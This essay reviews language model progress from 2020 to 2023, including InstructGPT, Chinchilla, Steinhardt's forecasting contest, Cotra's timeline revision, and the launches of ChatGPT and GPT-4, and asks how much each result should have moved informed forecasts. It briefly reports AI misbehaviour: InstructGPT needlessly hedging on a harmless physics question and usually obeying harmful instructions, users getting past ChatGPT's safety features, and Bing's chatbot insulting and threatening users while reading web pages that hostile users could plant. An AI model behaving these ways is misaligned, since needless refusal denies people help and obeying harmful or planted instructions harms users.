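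The contractors were judging how well an answer served the request, so their preference doesn't show that the small model had more knowledge than one over a hundred times its size. A model with more knowledge still does badly on that measure if its answers don't address the request. But the result did show how much of GPT-3's apparent weakness came from the way people had to use it. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for text that would make the untuned GPT-3 follow instructions when placed before a request. With the better text, GPT-3 lost to InstructGPT 71% of the time instead of 85%. If preferences follow the reward model's formula, an hour or two of work on the prompt closed about half of the gap in score.

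The tuning also took little compute. Training the full-size demonstration model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and the final version took 60, together less than 2% of the 3,640 used for GPT-3. Over 96% of the tuning data was in English, yet InstructGPT could often follow instructions in other languages and answer questions about code. GPT-3 could do these things too, but it needed more careful prompting. Tuning seems mostly to have elicited existing abilities rather than added new ones. Anyone who had judged the technology by GPT-3's raw behaviour now had a reason to raise their estimate of GPT-3 itself, almost two years after its release.

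Ouyang and colleagues also found the standard tests poorly reflected what customers wanted. Classification and question answering made up only about 18% of the prompts, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% and chat another 8%.

### What human feedback did and did not align

On ordinary requests where the answer should use only information from the prompt, such as summaries, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Contractors who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the 40 who had produced it, so the model had not simply learned the quirks of those 40 people.

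InstructGPT had still learned to satisfy the judgement of its contractors and the researchers who instructed them. Most of the contractors were English speakers in the United States or South-East Asia, and Ouyang and colleagues did not claim to have aligned the model with human values in general. Some of its faults probably came from the feedback. In one example, the model replied that nobody could accurately predict what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed. The researchers suspected that contractors had rewarded caution because their instructions told them to. The model also accepted the false premise of a question about why it is important to eat socks after meditating, and offered several theories.

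According to the InstructGPT paper, the model's greatest limitation was that it usually followed even harmful instructions. It produced less toxic text than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, about the same amount when given no such instruction, and much more when told to be toxic. It was no better than GPT-3 on two tests of social bias.

These results should have only slightly changed people's views on how hard AI is to align. The method depends on people being able to tell a good answer from a bad one, which they usually can when the task is to write a story or summarise a page. Pessimists mostly worry about systems whose work people can no longer judge. Most of them, like optimists, could have expected human feedback to succeed on easier tasks, so the Bayes factor is close to 1. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their work did not address the problems that arise only with superhuman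 systems. The method's low cost was better news, since developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique that is inexpensive and also makes the product more useful.

### Chain-of-thought prompting, PaLM and Chinchilla

The best argument against scaling in 2021 was that larger models did not seem to reason much better. GPT-3's method of learning from examples in the prompt worked poorly on problems that take several steps, and often improved little as models grew. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang et al., January 2022) found that this was partly a result of how people posed the problems. Each example usually gave only a question and its answer. The Google researchers added the intermediate steps, and the model then wrote out its own steps before answering a new question.

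"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" reported that models solved more problems when the examples in their prompts included the reasoning steps. With eight such examples, and no change to the models' parameters, the largest GPT and PaLM models more than doubled their scores on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. PaLM set a new record on the test, beating a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned for it.

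To find out why the method worked, the researchers prompted the model to produce a row of dots instead of reasoning, which gave it extra computation but no written steps. They also tried putting the reasoning after the answer. Neither helped, so the gain seems to have come from writing out the steps before answering. The reasoning was sound in 48 of 50 correct answers sampled from another Google model.

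Small models gained nothing from the method. They wrote fluent but illogical steps and often did worse than before, and improvement appeared only at around 100 billion parameters. For the question of whether scaling suffices, this was a significant result. The nearly flat curve that had supported the sceptics turned into a rising one when people asked the questions differently. The models still made plenty of mistakes, but it became harder to argue that scale did nothing for reasoning. (OpenAI later trained o1 to produce such steps, instead of relying on examples in the prompt.)

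DeepMind's Chinchilla paper, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., March 2022), showed that developers had been using their computation inefficiently. After training more than 400 models, Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and the amount of text should grow at the same rate. With 100 times more computation, a developer should make the model 10 times larger and train it on 10 times more text, whereas the 2020 scaling laws had recommended a model about 29 times larger. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, the earlier recommendation was biased towards large models because it was based on the early stages of training, before the models had finished improving.

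Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule by training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens of text, or 20 tokens per parameter. Training took the same amount of computation as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had four times as many parameters but was trained on a quarter of the text. The new model did better than Gopher across a wide range of tests. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams in specialised subjects, it scored 67.5%, more than 7 points above Gopher.

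GPT-3 and PaLM were each trained on fewer than 2 tokens per parameter. Computation is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens, so by the new rule OpenAI could have obtained better predictions with the computation it used for GPT-3 by training a model of about 50 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. Nobody could have worked this out from the 2020 papers.

### Steinhardt's forecasting contest

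Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, funded a forecasting contest that recorded what informed people expected before these results. His group opened it in August 2021 on Hypermind, a platform where forecasters earn money for accurate probabilities. The forecasters predicted the best published score on each of four benchmarks at the end of June in each of the next four years. Steinhardt compared the first year's forecasts with the results in *AI Forecasting One Year In* (2022).

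| Benchmark | Task | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | solve competition mathematics problems | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | answer exam questions in specialised subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | recognise what happens in a video | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | classify images altered to cause errors | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MMLU result came from Chinchilla, and the MATH result came from Minerva, a version of PaLM that Google had trained further on mathematical and scientific text. Minerva wrote out its reasoning, and Google took the most common answer from many attempts at each problem. The best score on MATH had been 6.9% when the contest opened, and the forecasters had not expected 50% until 2025.

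Both results were above the forecasters' 90% intervals, which would normally leave about a 5% chance of a score above the interval. This was partly bad luck. Google published Minerva on 30 June, the day the forecasts came due, and the error on MATH would have been much smaller if the deadline had been one day earlier. The platform also limited how much uncertainty forecasters could express on some questions. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought that without the limit the MMLU result might have fallen within his interval, but the MATH result would very probably still have been above his 95th percentile.

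The prizes were small as well, averaging about $80 per participant for each benchmark. But Steinhardt had separately paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record and a particular interest in AI, who could express as much uncertainty as they liked. They gave only about a 25% chance that the top score on MATH would pass 50.3% by 2026. Steinhardt, whose own group created MATH, had found even the Hypermind forecasts surprisingly bold. He believed a typical machine-learning researcher would have done worse still, though he had no recorded predictions to prove it.

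These errors measure how much new information the results carried more directly than anyone's memory of being surprised. The forecasters could read about GPT-3 and the scaling laws, had money at stake, and gave probabilities in advance. If the 2020 papers had already implied the results of mid-2022, at least some of the forecasters should have come closer. Forecasters also don't always underestimate progress on hard benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* records that the median forecast for 2025 on a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems was 40%, and the result was 40.7%.

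A result can surprise both sides of a debate and still favour one. If a believer in scaling would have given such a MATH score a 15% chance and a doubter 3%, the result multiplies the odds in favour of scaling by 5. The true factor is uncertain, because Minerva relied on more than size. When Steinhardt's group released MATH in 2021, it warned that accuracy was rising very slowly with model size and that substantial progress would need better algorithms. Chain-of-thought prompting was arguably a better algorithm, though a very simple one. In a discussion of the results in summer 2022, one commenter described the methods behind both records as mostly unoriginal techniques combined with massive computation. That description favours the view that scaling needs only modest help from new ideas.

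Not quite everyone was surprised. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern listed mathematics under "wildcards", with a question mark, as a field where progress might suddenly accelerate. He wrote this around GPT-3's second anniversary, about a month before Minerva.

Anyone who followed these results had learned a large part of the news of 2022 five months before ChatGPT. Someone who had stopped reading after GPT-3 still had to catch up, so her reaction to ChatGPT could reasonably include her reaction to those earlier results.

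### Cotra's revision of August 2022

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, published her revised beliefs that summer. In a long 2020 report, she had forecast *transformative AI* by estimating how much computation it would take to train a model comparable to the human brain. She explained in AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), a podcast interview, that "transformative" meant software that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the world economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25.

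In 2020 she gave this a 15% chance of happening by 2036, with a median of about 2050. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she raised the chance to 35% and moved the median to about 2040. She calculated the implied Bayes factor herself:

(0.35 / 0.65) / (0.15 / 0.85) ≈ 3.05

Most of this came from changes in her own reasoning rather than from the new models. She listed her reasons roughly in order of importance, and the first four were of this kind. She now thought that AI could transform the world by automating most AI research, without first having to automate nearly everything a remote worker does. A system for that purpose might not need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, which would make it cheaper to train. She also thought it more likely that scaling up language models to roughly the size of a brain would be enough, and she took into account that profitable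 AI products could attract more investment in research.

Her fifth and sixth reasons were evidence from the intervening two years. Deep learning had continued to improve with scale, but she had already given this an 80% chance in 2020, so it changed her view only modestly. Progress on some benchmarks had also been faster than forecast, though she wasn't sure how much weight to give that. Her last reason was that she had underestimated, by nearly ten times, how much computation a dollar bought in 2020. The factor of 3 therefore exceeds what she thought the new results alone justified. It also suggests that people can reasonably change their minds a lot in a period when the published evidence has moved them only a little.

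Chinchilla shows how the same result can move two people's forecasts in opposite directions. Cotra's method started from a model of fixed size, based on the brain, and asked how much data it would need. Chinchilla implied that it would need more, which made the date later. Several readers objected that a way to get good models with less computation must make the date earlier. One of them worked out that they disagreed because the better recipe reduces the computation needed to reach a target loss, whereas Cotra had started from a target size. Whether Chinchilla's Bayes factor for short timelines was above or below 1 therefore depended on which quantity a person had held fixed.

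Readers also questioned her assumption that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result only every two and a half years, citing published work on image recognition that had found a halving every 16 months. Cotra knew of that work in 2020 but chose a slower rate because she thought researchers would find it harder to improve efficiency on a task nobody could yet measure. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a review from 2026, concludes that this assumption was her model's worst failure. The model was close on spending and hardware prices, but algorithmic efficiency grew by about 200% a year instead of the 30% she had assumed, which suggests that she gave the image recognition results too little weight.

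She acknowledged pressures on her judgement in both directions. Large revisions to her timelines would make her earlier work look unreasonable, which gave her a reason to revise them too slowly. But most of her friends expected powerful AI soon, and she had spent two years hearing that her timelines were too long and almost never that they were too short.

What had pushed her the other way was some surprise that companies had not done more to turn language models into valuable products, such as assistants that write emails or do simple shopping. Either the models were less impressive than she had thought, or making capable models useful was harder. A reader suggested that the reason might instead be fear of bad publicity, which Gwern also expected to hold large companies back.

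## ChatGPT, November 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 with a blog post and no research paper. The chatbot was technically less novel than GPT-3, Chinchilla or Minerva, but it drew far more attention.

### From GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 to ChatGPT

OpenAI said in its launch post that it had fine-tuned ChatGPT from a model in its GPT-3.5 series that had finished training in early 2022. It had trained the series on text and code from before the last quarter of 2021. Early news reports often placed ChatGPT a generation too early by calling it a GPT-3 chatbot. AIwire (2022) reported a week after the launch that OpenAI had never announced GPT-3.5 before. But the company had already been selling access to models from the series under other names.

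| Date | Model | What was new | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | GPT-3 | 175 billion parameters, trained only to predict text | developers whom OpenAI approved |
| January 2022 | InstructGPT | tuning with human feedback to follow instructions | API customers |
| March 2022 | text-davinci-002 | a newer base model, tuned to imitate answers that people had rated highly | API customers |
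| late November 2022 | text-davinci-003 | reinforcement learning with a reward model, as for InstructGPT | API customers |
| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT | tuning on conversations, and a free chat page | anyone with an account |

OpenAI tuned ChatGPT with the InstructGPT method and one addition, which The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* describes. Human trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. Trainers also talked to the chatbot. OpenAI picked messages at random from those conversations, had the model write several alternatives to each, and asked the trainers to rank them. OpenAI repeated this process several times.

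Conversational language models also predated ChatGPT. Google announced LaMDA, a language model built for dialogue, in 2021, and DeepMind described Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback, in September 2022. Hardly anyone outside the two companies could use them.

### What its makers thought they had

Several of the people who built ChatGPT agreed that little in it was new when MIT Technology Review interviewed them for Heaven's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (2023). Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, said the company had seen it as a "research preview". It was a more polished version of two-year-old technology, and the company hoped to learn from people's reactions what to fix. Liam Fedus, a scientist on the team, said, "We didn't want to oversell it as a big fundamental advance." The team also said that ChatGPT barely differed from earlier models on standard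 benchmarks, and that much the same base models had been available through the API for almost a year.

"Almost a year" is a slight overstatement, since text-davinci-002 had been out for eight months and the first InstructGPT models for ten. OpenAI's launch post gave no benchmark scores to check the other statement against. But companies rarely understate how new their products are, and the dates in the table fit what the team said.

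OpenAI's staff expected little from ChatGPT before its launch. "None of us were that enamored by it," Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Forbes, as quoted in Nolan's *OpenAI staff didn't think ChatGPT would be 'useful'*. The day before the release, he told staff to expect no more than one Twitter thread with 5,000 likes, according to Business Insider's *OpenAI's president had no idea ChatGPT would be such a hit* (2023). Some of the team wanted to wait for GPT-4, which was already in development. Others thought a chatbot built on a two-year-old model might seem boring, according to a New York Times article reprinted by Khaleej Times as *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*. Meta's recent releases were also discouraging. Its chatbot BlenderBot had flopped that year, and it had withdrawn Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days.

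The staff didn't predict how people would react to ChatGPT, and their surprise is evidence about the audience more than about the model. They knew the model better than anyone and had been using similar systems every day, so they would have been the first to notice if its abilities had been a large advance on what they already had.

### How much attention it drew

ChatGPT gained its first million users in five days. Estimates of its use at the end of January 2023 differ by a factor of about three. UBS analysts, using data from the web-traffic firm Similarweb, estimated that it had 100 million monthly users and about 13 million visitors on an average day. They could not recall a consumer internet app that had grown faster. Their estimate became the famous one, but two people with access to the figures told the New York Times that ChatGPT had more than 30 million users and roughly 5 million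 visits a day. Even the lower estimate implies much faster growth than Instagram's, which took nearly a year to reach 10 million users.

Researchers at rival companies were annoyed. As the New York Times reported, some pointed out that the underlying technology was not strictly new, and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, publicly played down its novelty. LeCun had an interest in saying so, because Meta had just withdrawn a model to widespread mockery, but he was right about the technology, and OpenAI's staff agreed.

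All three causes of salience were present. ChatGPT wrote fluent prose on any subject, in sharp contrast to the voice assistants and customer-service bots that people knew. It surprised anyone who had not followed the research, and it was hard to avoid once millions of people were posting their conversations. None of this depended on how much ChatGPT added to what researchers had already published.

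### What someone who followed the field could still learn

Its makers' account leaves three ways in which ChatGPT could reasonably have changed an informed person's mind.

Tuning a model for conversation mattered more than some informed people had expected. In an online discussion in early 2023, one participant recalled generating dialogues with text-davinci-002 and running several small Turing tests, in which a person tries to tell a machine from a human by its answers. He was not impressed by the results, but when he tried ChatGPT on the day it came out, he quickly felt that it was much better at dialogue. Another participant thought ChatGPT was roughly equal to text-davinci-003, though more annoying and with a worse interface. Both could be right, because text-davinci-003 was only a few days older than ChatGPT. People who had last used text-davinci-002, released that spring, would have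 noticed an improvement that users of the newer model would hardly have seen.

The InstructGPT paper had already shown that tuning could make a model far more pleasant to use without making it more knowledgeable. An informed reader could still have doubted that anyone would turn such a model into a product people wanted. In August 2022, Ajeya Cotra had counted the shortage of valuable products as a reason for longer AI timelines. ChatGPT weakened that reason considerably, because OpenAI had made it from a model finished months earlier. The reason still had some force, because people who tried a free chat page had not shown that they would pay for it or rely on it at work.

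The second is access. Technology companies exaggerate, and few people who read about GPT-3 in 2020 could test it themselves. A commenter on the forum LessWrong made this argument by contrasting ChatGPT with IBM's Watson, which beat two champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Viewers impressed by the broadcast could never put their own questions to Watson, and the results were disappointing when IBM later marketed it for medicine and many other uses. After that, it was sensible to ignore companies' claims about their AI.

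A small calculation shows how much a person's own test can add. Suppose that a company would certainly praise its chatbot if it were good, and would do so two times in three if it were poor. Its praise then multiplies the odds that the chatbot is good by only 1.5. Now a sceptical reader asks ten questions of her own. A good chatbot would answer each one well 80% of the time and a poor one 30% of the time, and she gets eight good answers:

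BF = (0.8 / 0.3)⁸ × (0.2 / 0.7)² ≈ 209

The numbers are invented, and ten questions from one person aren't fully independent, since somebody who asks only for poems learns nothing about arithmetic. But even a tenth of that factor would be much stronger evidence than the company's praise. The calculation also assumes that she can recognise a good answer. ChatGPT often stated false things fluently, and if a poor chatbot's mistakes look as convincing to her as a good one's correct answers, the factor falls to 1. A person therefore learned most by asking about subjects she knew well.

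This reader doesn't match any of the four observers in the earlier example. She isn't the newcomer, because she had heard of GPT-3. She isn't quite the neglecter either, because the evidence that reached her before 2022 was weak and she gave it about the weight it deserved. Her large change of mind in December 2022 can therefore be explained without assuming she made an error. She is partly responsible for the delay, though. OpenAI dropped the waiting list for its API in November 2021, so for a year before ChatGPT came out she could have run the same test by signing up as a developer, if she had known she could.

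The third is how people and companies reacted. GPT-3 had made timelines depend partly on how much companies would spend on the next model, and mass demand gives them a reason to spend. In December 2022 the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" over the threat to its search business. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in early February 2023. It already had a capable model, LaMDA, but until then it had lacked a strong enough reason to accept the risk of bad publicity.

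Microsoft's investment in OpenAI is weaker evidence of ChatGPT's effect than it looks, because Microsoft was probably interested before anyone knew how popular ChatGPT would be. On 10 January 2023, Fortune (2023) reported that Microsoft was discussing an investment of $10 billion, in a deal that could value OpenAI at about $29 billion. Later that month the two companies announced a renewed partnership, and TechSpot repeated an estimate of $10 billion over several years. According to the Fortune report, documents sent to investors had listed the end of 2022, a month after ChatGPT's launch, as the target for closing the deal. Deals of that size usually take longer than a month to arrange. Microsoft had also worked closely with OpenAI for years and knew what else the company was building.

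### Christiano and Habryka on the missing $10 billion

Paul Christiano and Oliver Habryka, who had both followed language models closely, disagreed about how much of this reaction ChatGPT caused. Christiano had led much of OpenAI's early work on RLHF before leaving at the start of 2021. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023), he defended that work against the charge that it had made AI more profitable and so brought dangerous systems closer. Habryka, who runs LessWrong, where the essay appeared, disagreed in the comments. Both had a stake in the answer, since Christiano was defending his own career and Habryka had been arguing for two years that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling language models.

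Habryka argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He thought ChatGPT alone was equivalent to on the order of $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, because it set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. He also did not think someone else would have done it anyway. He believed that no other laboratory focused on capabilities had built a system for RLHF, apart from Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded. However, DeepMind had built one for Sparrow.

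Christiano replied that the model had improved considerably between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, but only modestly between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, which added reinforcement learning. He thought three other things mattered much more: OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk to ordinary users instead of serving developers, it had made the chatbot easy to access, and the public had not appreciated the progress since GPT-3, "or even how good GPT-3 was". He thought training on well-written dialogues without any reinforcement learning would have had a very similar effect. In his view, ChatGPT mattered because of "a big mismatch between people's perceptions" and what language models could do, which was going to close eventually, probably with GPT-4 if not before.

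Part of the dispute over money was a misunderstanding. Christiano doubted that ChatGPT's reception had raised OpenAI's valuation by $10 billion, since the valuation also reflected GPT-4, the programming model Codex and the image generator DALL-E. Habryka answered that he had meant investment in the whole industry, much of it inside Google. He guessed that total AI investment in 2023 would be $200 billion to $500 billion, that such totals varied by about half from year to year, and that about half of that variation depended on which products took off. Product success would then account for $50 billion to $125 billion, and ChatGPT would need to explain 8% to 20% of that to have added $10 billion. Another commenter thought these totals were too high and guessed about $50 billion for the major companies together. Christiano said he could probably accept an increase of $10 billion if investment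 was defined that broadly, since it would be only 2% to 5% of Habryka's total.

He also corrected the arithmetic in Habryka's favour. He had complained earlier that if every cause were as large as Habryka claimed for this one, the causes would add up to far more than the whole variation in investment. But when independent causes combine, it is their variances that add up, meaning the squares of their typical effects. A hundred causes that each move investment up or down by $10 billion give

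100 × ($10 billion)² = ($100 billion)²

so the total typically varies by $100 billion, although each cause accounts for only 1% of the variance. A $10 billion effect therefore didn't require ChatGPT to be a tenth of the story.

Christiano and Habryka ended up with fairly close estimates of how much ChatGPT sped up AI. Christiano guessed that if OpenAI had never released it, powerful AI would have arrived 1 to 4 weeks later, and Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks. Habryka expected the new money to go more directly into building very general AI than most AI investment did. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had changed the race between companies much more than his estimate suggested.

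Christiano's claim that the gap was bound to close implies a rough upper limit on the delay. GPT-4 came out 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If GPT-4 would have caused the same excitement by itself, ChatGPT brought the excitement forward by 15 weeks. It probably brought powerful AI forward by less, because much of the work was already under way. The limit doesn't hold if ChatGPT's success changed the scale of the reaction as well as its date, which was Habryka's worry.

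Comparing ChatGPT with Microsoft's Bing chatbot can't isolate the effect of RLHF, because the two products differed in too many other ways. In February 2023 Habryka treated the comparison as a test of whether RLHF had been necessary. Microsoft had added the chatbot to its search engine, and users soon posted conversations in which it insulted and threatened them. Gwern had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF, and Habryka concluded that RLHF made the difference between a product a company could sell and one it couldn't. Another participant blamed careless training, since the Bing chatbot kept repeating itself and older models tuned without RLHF did not. Microsoft later confirmed that the chatbot ran on GPT-4, not GPT-3.5. The chatbot also read web pages, which hostile users could plant.

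Even Habryka's 16 weeks is shorter than the changes that individuals made to their timelines. Suppose that after using ChatGPT, someone expected powerful AI five years sooner than she had before. ChatGPT's effect on investment could justify at most a few months of that change. To justify the rest, she must have learned something that was already true before the launch, such as how capable the models were or how ready companies were to spend on them. That can be a good reason to change a forecast, but only if she had not already taken it into account.

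### What an insider and a newcomer should have concluded

An insider here is someone who had read the main papers of 2020 to 2022 and used OpenAI's API. A newcomer is someone whose first modern language model was ChatGPT.

The insider should hardly have changed his view on whether scaling suffices, because OpenAI had tested no larger scale and the base model was months old. The factor of 1.2 in the earlier example is probably too high for anyone who had spent time with text-davinci-002. The newcomer had good reason to change his view a lot, but not from using ChatGPT alone. It demonstrated what the system could do without showing that the ability came from more parameters, data and computation. To learn that, he had to find out about GPT-2, GPT-3 and the curves that connect them, which would give him nearly three years of evidence at once.

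ChatGPT gave both the insider and the newcomer little evidence about how hard AI is to align. OpenAI had trained it to reject inappropriate requests, whereas InstructGPT had usually followed harmful ones, and users soon found ways around some of its safety features. The insider already knew that this kind of training does not guarantee that a model will refuse. A newcomer who had assumed that programmers decide what a program will say was right to become more worried when he saw that they could not fully control ChatGPT. But ChatGPT, like InstructGPT, did not test whether developers can control systems whose work people can no longer check.

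The insider had reason to shorten her timeline a little, because more money was coming and the lack of products had become a weaker argument for expecting delay. A newcomer who had assumed that machines were decades away from holding a coherent conversation could reasonably have brought his forecast forward by many years.

Society's response was the one question on which the insider had as much to learn as the newcomer, since not even OpenAI had foreseen the demand. An insider who, like Gwern, had expected large companies to hold back may have had more to learn. The evidence on competition was clear, as Google and Microsoft both launched or announced chatbots within ten weeks. The evidence on regulation was less clear. Habryka feared that governments would find it much harder to regulate AI with both companies committed to it. Another commenter replied that large companies often welcome rules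 that burden their smaller rivals, and that sudden disruption could make the public keener on regulation. In February 2023 there was little evidence to show which of them was right.

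## GPT-4, March 2023

When ChatGPT came out, OpenAI already had a much stronger model. It had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, according to the *GPT-4 System Card*, a document on the model's risks. The company then spent about six months testing and adjusting it before the public launch on 14 March 2023.

### Who knew about GPT-4 in 2022

From August 2022 OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts to look for dangerous or faulty behaviour in GPT-4. A few customers also got early access, including Nathan Labenz, whose company makes video advertisements with AI. He said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in late 2023 that within days he was using the model instead of Google, and that he preferred it to going to a doctor. He judged it better than the average person at most tasks and close to expert level on routine ones, though he saw no sign that it could produce new science. He dropped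 his other work to test it.

Other people with access were less impressed. An OpenAI employee asked Labenz whether he thought the model could be useful in knowledge work, and explained that the company had been wrong before about which models would catch on. One tester reported no improvement over GPT-3, which Labenz attributed to bad prompting. When he became worried and asked well-connected people in the field for advice, they had heard only rumours. A member of OpenAI's board told him they had seen a demonstration and heard that the model was quite good. This is one man's account, and it reflects well on him, but it suggests that even some insiders were slow to take in the evidence.

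The dates help to explain why OpenAI's staff found ChatGPT unexciting, since some of them had a better model to compare it with. Write F for the news of GPT-4 and C for the news of ChatGPT. The product rule gives

BF(F) × BF(C, given F) = BF(C) × BF(F, given C)

The order in which someone sees ChatGPT and GPT-4 affects how much they learn from each, but it should not affect what they believe after seeing both. An insider who saw GPT-4 first had almost nothing left to learn from ChatGPT about what models could do, while a member of the public learned from ChatGPT in November 2022 and from GPT-4 in March 2023. If asked which release changed their mind, the two would give different answers even if both had reasoned perfectly.

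The lag was also a small piece of evidence. An outsider who assumed in March 2023 that GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest work was about seven months behind. Correcting for that could justify shortening a timeline by some months, but not by years.

OpenAI had considered waiting longer. It asked forecasters with good track records how the launch might affect competition between AI companies. They predicted that waiting another six months and publicizing the launch more quietly would both reduce the pressure to race.

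### What OpenAI predicted from smaller models

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two successful predictions. One was of the final loss, for which the company fitted this scaling law to small models trained in the same way:

L(C) = aC^b + c

The exponent b is negative, so the first term shrinks as computation C grows. The constant c is the error that no amount of computation would remove. The small models each used at most a 10,000th of GPT-4's computation. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss shortly after the main training run began, without looking at partial results. It measured the loss on internal code that it had kept out of the training data, and the fitted curve predicted it with high accuracy.

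Loss says little about what a model can do, so OpenAI also tried to predict a score on HumanEval, a test in which the model writes short Python functions. This time it used models with up to a 1,000th of GPT-4's computation. It assumed that the average of −ln(pass rate) would fall along a power law:

−average of ln(pass rate) = α × C^−k

As an invented example, suppose a small model's typical pass rate is 5%, so −ln(0.05) is 3.0, and each tenfold increase in computation reduces this quantity by 30%. It falls to 2.1, then 1.47, then 1.03, and the pass rate rises from 5% to 12%, then 23%, then 36%.

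OpenAI recorded its predictions before training finished. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The published graph covers the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. Predictions for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. The method uses the logarithm of the pass rate, which is undefined at zero, so it works only on problems that every model in the comparison solves at least once in many attempts. It can therefore forecast how fast a weak ability will grow, but not whether an ability completely absent in the smaller models will appear.

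GPT-4 reversed a downward trend on a task called hindsight neglect, in which the model has to judge whether a bet was worth taking given the odds, even when the result points the other way. The task came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. Accuracy had fallen as models grew, so anyone extending the trend would have predicted a further decline. OpenAI gave this as an example of a capability that remained hard to predict.

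Outsiders saw the predictions and the results on the same day. A researcher inside OpenAI who had trusted the fitted curve needed to change her mind only a little when GPT-4's results matched it, but everyone else learned only in March 2023 that the trend had continued. They also got less detail than in 2020. OpenAI withheld the model's size, its training data and the computation it had used, citing competition and safety, and the graphs showed computation only as a fraction of GPT-4's. Outsiders could not repeat for GPT-4 the calculation Gwern had made for GPT-3, say how much the improvement had cost, or check whether the company had made other predictions that failed.

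### How much better it was than GPT-3.5

Outsiders could at least judge the test scores. The last column gives the best earlier result from any system, including systems built or tuned for each test.

| Test | Task | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | answer exam questions in 57 subjects | 70.0 | 86.4 | 75.2 |
| HumanEval | write Python functions | 48.1 | 67.0 | 65.8 |
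| GSM8K | solve school mathematics problems | 57.1 | 92.0 | 87.3 |
| WinoGrande | work out what a pronoun refers to | 81.6 | 87.5 | 85.1 |
| DROP | read a passage and calculate from it | 64.1 | 80.9 | 88.4 |

GPT-4 cut the share of wrong answers on MMLU by more than half. On DROP, it more than doubled GPT-3's score. The gains on GSM8K and HumanEval are less impressive than they look. OpenAI had included part of GSM8K's training set in GPT-4's training data. On HumanEval, the earlier record of 65.8 belonged to GPT-3.5 combined with CodeT, a method for choosing among many candidate programs, so a better way of using the older model had already brought it close to GPT-4's score.

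GPT-4's exam results improved unevenly. Its score rose from around the 40th percentile to the 88th on the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and from the 25th to the 80th on the quantitative part of the GRE, a graduate school admission test. On an advanced high school calculus exam marked from 1 to 5, it rose from 1 to 4. It did not improve on the GRE's writing section or on two advanced English exams, and it stayed below the 5th percentile in Codeforces programming contests.

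The base model did as well, on average, on multiple-choice exam questions as the version tuned with human feedback. The improvement therefore came mostly from the original training, whereas ChatGPT's had come largely from tuning and access. This makes GPT-4 better evidence about scaling than ChatGPT, although OpenAI disclosed too little to show how much of the improvement came from more computation and how much from better data or methods.

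After ChatGPT, the follower in the earlier example was 83% confident that scaling goes far. She might have given a model as good as GPT-4 a 60% chance of appearing by March 2023 if scaling goes far, and a 30% chance if it doesn't. In that case, GPT-4 doubled her odds and raised her confidence to 91%. These numbers are invented, like the earlier ones. But a factor as low as ChatGPT's 1.2 is hard to defend for GPT-4, because its larger training run could have produced a disappointing model and didn't.

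The difference was smaller in everyday use. In a blind comparison by OpenAI, people preferred GPT-4's answers to GPT-3.5's on 70.2% of 5,214 prompts from its customers. In log odds, that is about half of InstructGPT's lead over GPT-3. Both models handle many everyday requests well, so someone who used GPT-4 only to write emails could reasonably have seen little reason for the excitement.

### The bar exam

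GPT-4's most widely repeated result was its score on the Uniform Bar Exam, which most American states use to license lawyers. OpenAI reported 298 points out of 400, around the 90th percentile of test-takers, compared with 213 and the 10th percentile for GPT-3.5. The legal press repeated the figure under headlines such as the ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile*.

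The organization that writes the bar exam doesn't publish percentiles, and OpenAI gave no source for the one it reported. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that OpenAI's figure matches a percentile chart for the February exam in Illinois. Most people who take the exam in February are retaking it after failing in July, and they score much lower than other test-takers. On the July chart, the same score is at about the 68th percentile.

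Martínez then estimated how GPT-4 would compare with people taking the exam for the first time. They average 287.6 points, and his estimates imply a standard deviation of about 35. GPT-4's score is therefore 0.3 standard deviations above their average, which is the 62nd percentile. Many of those people fail, so he also compared it with the ones who pass. About 31% of first-timers score below 270, the most common pass mark. Leaving them out gives

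(62 − 31) / (100 − 31) ≈ 45%

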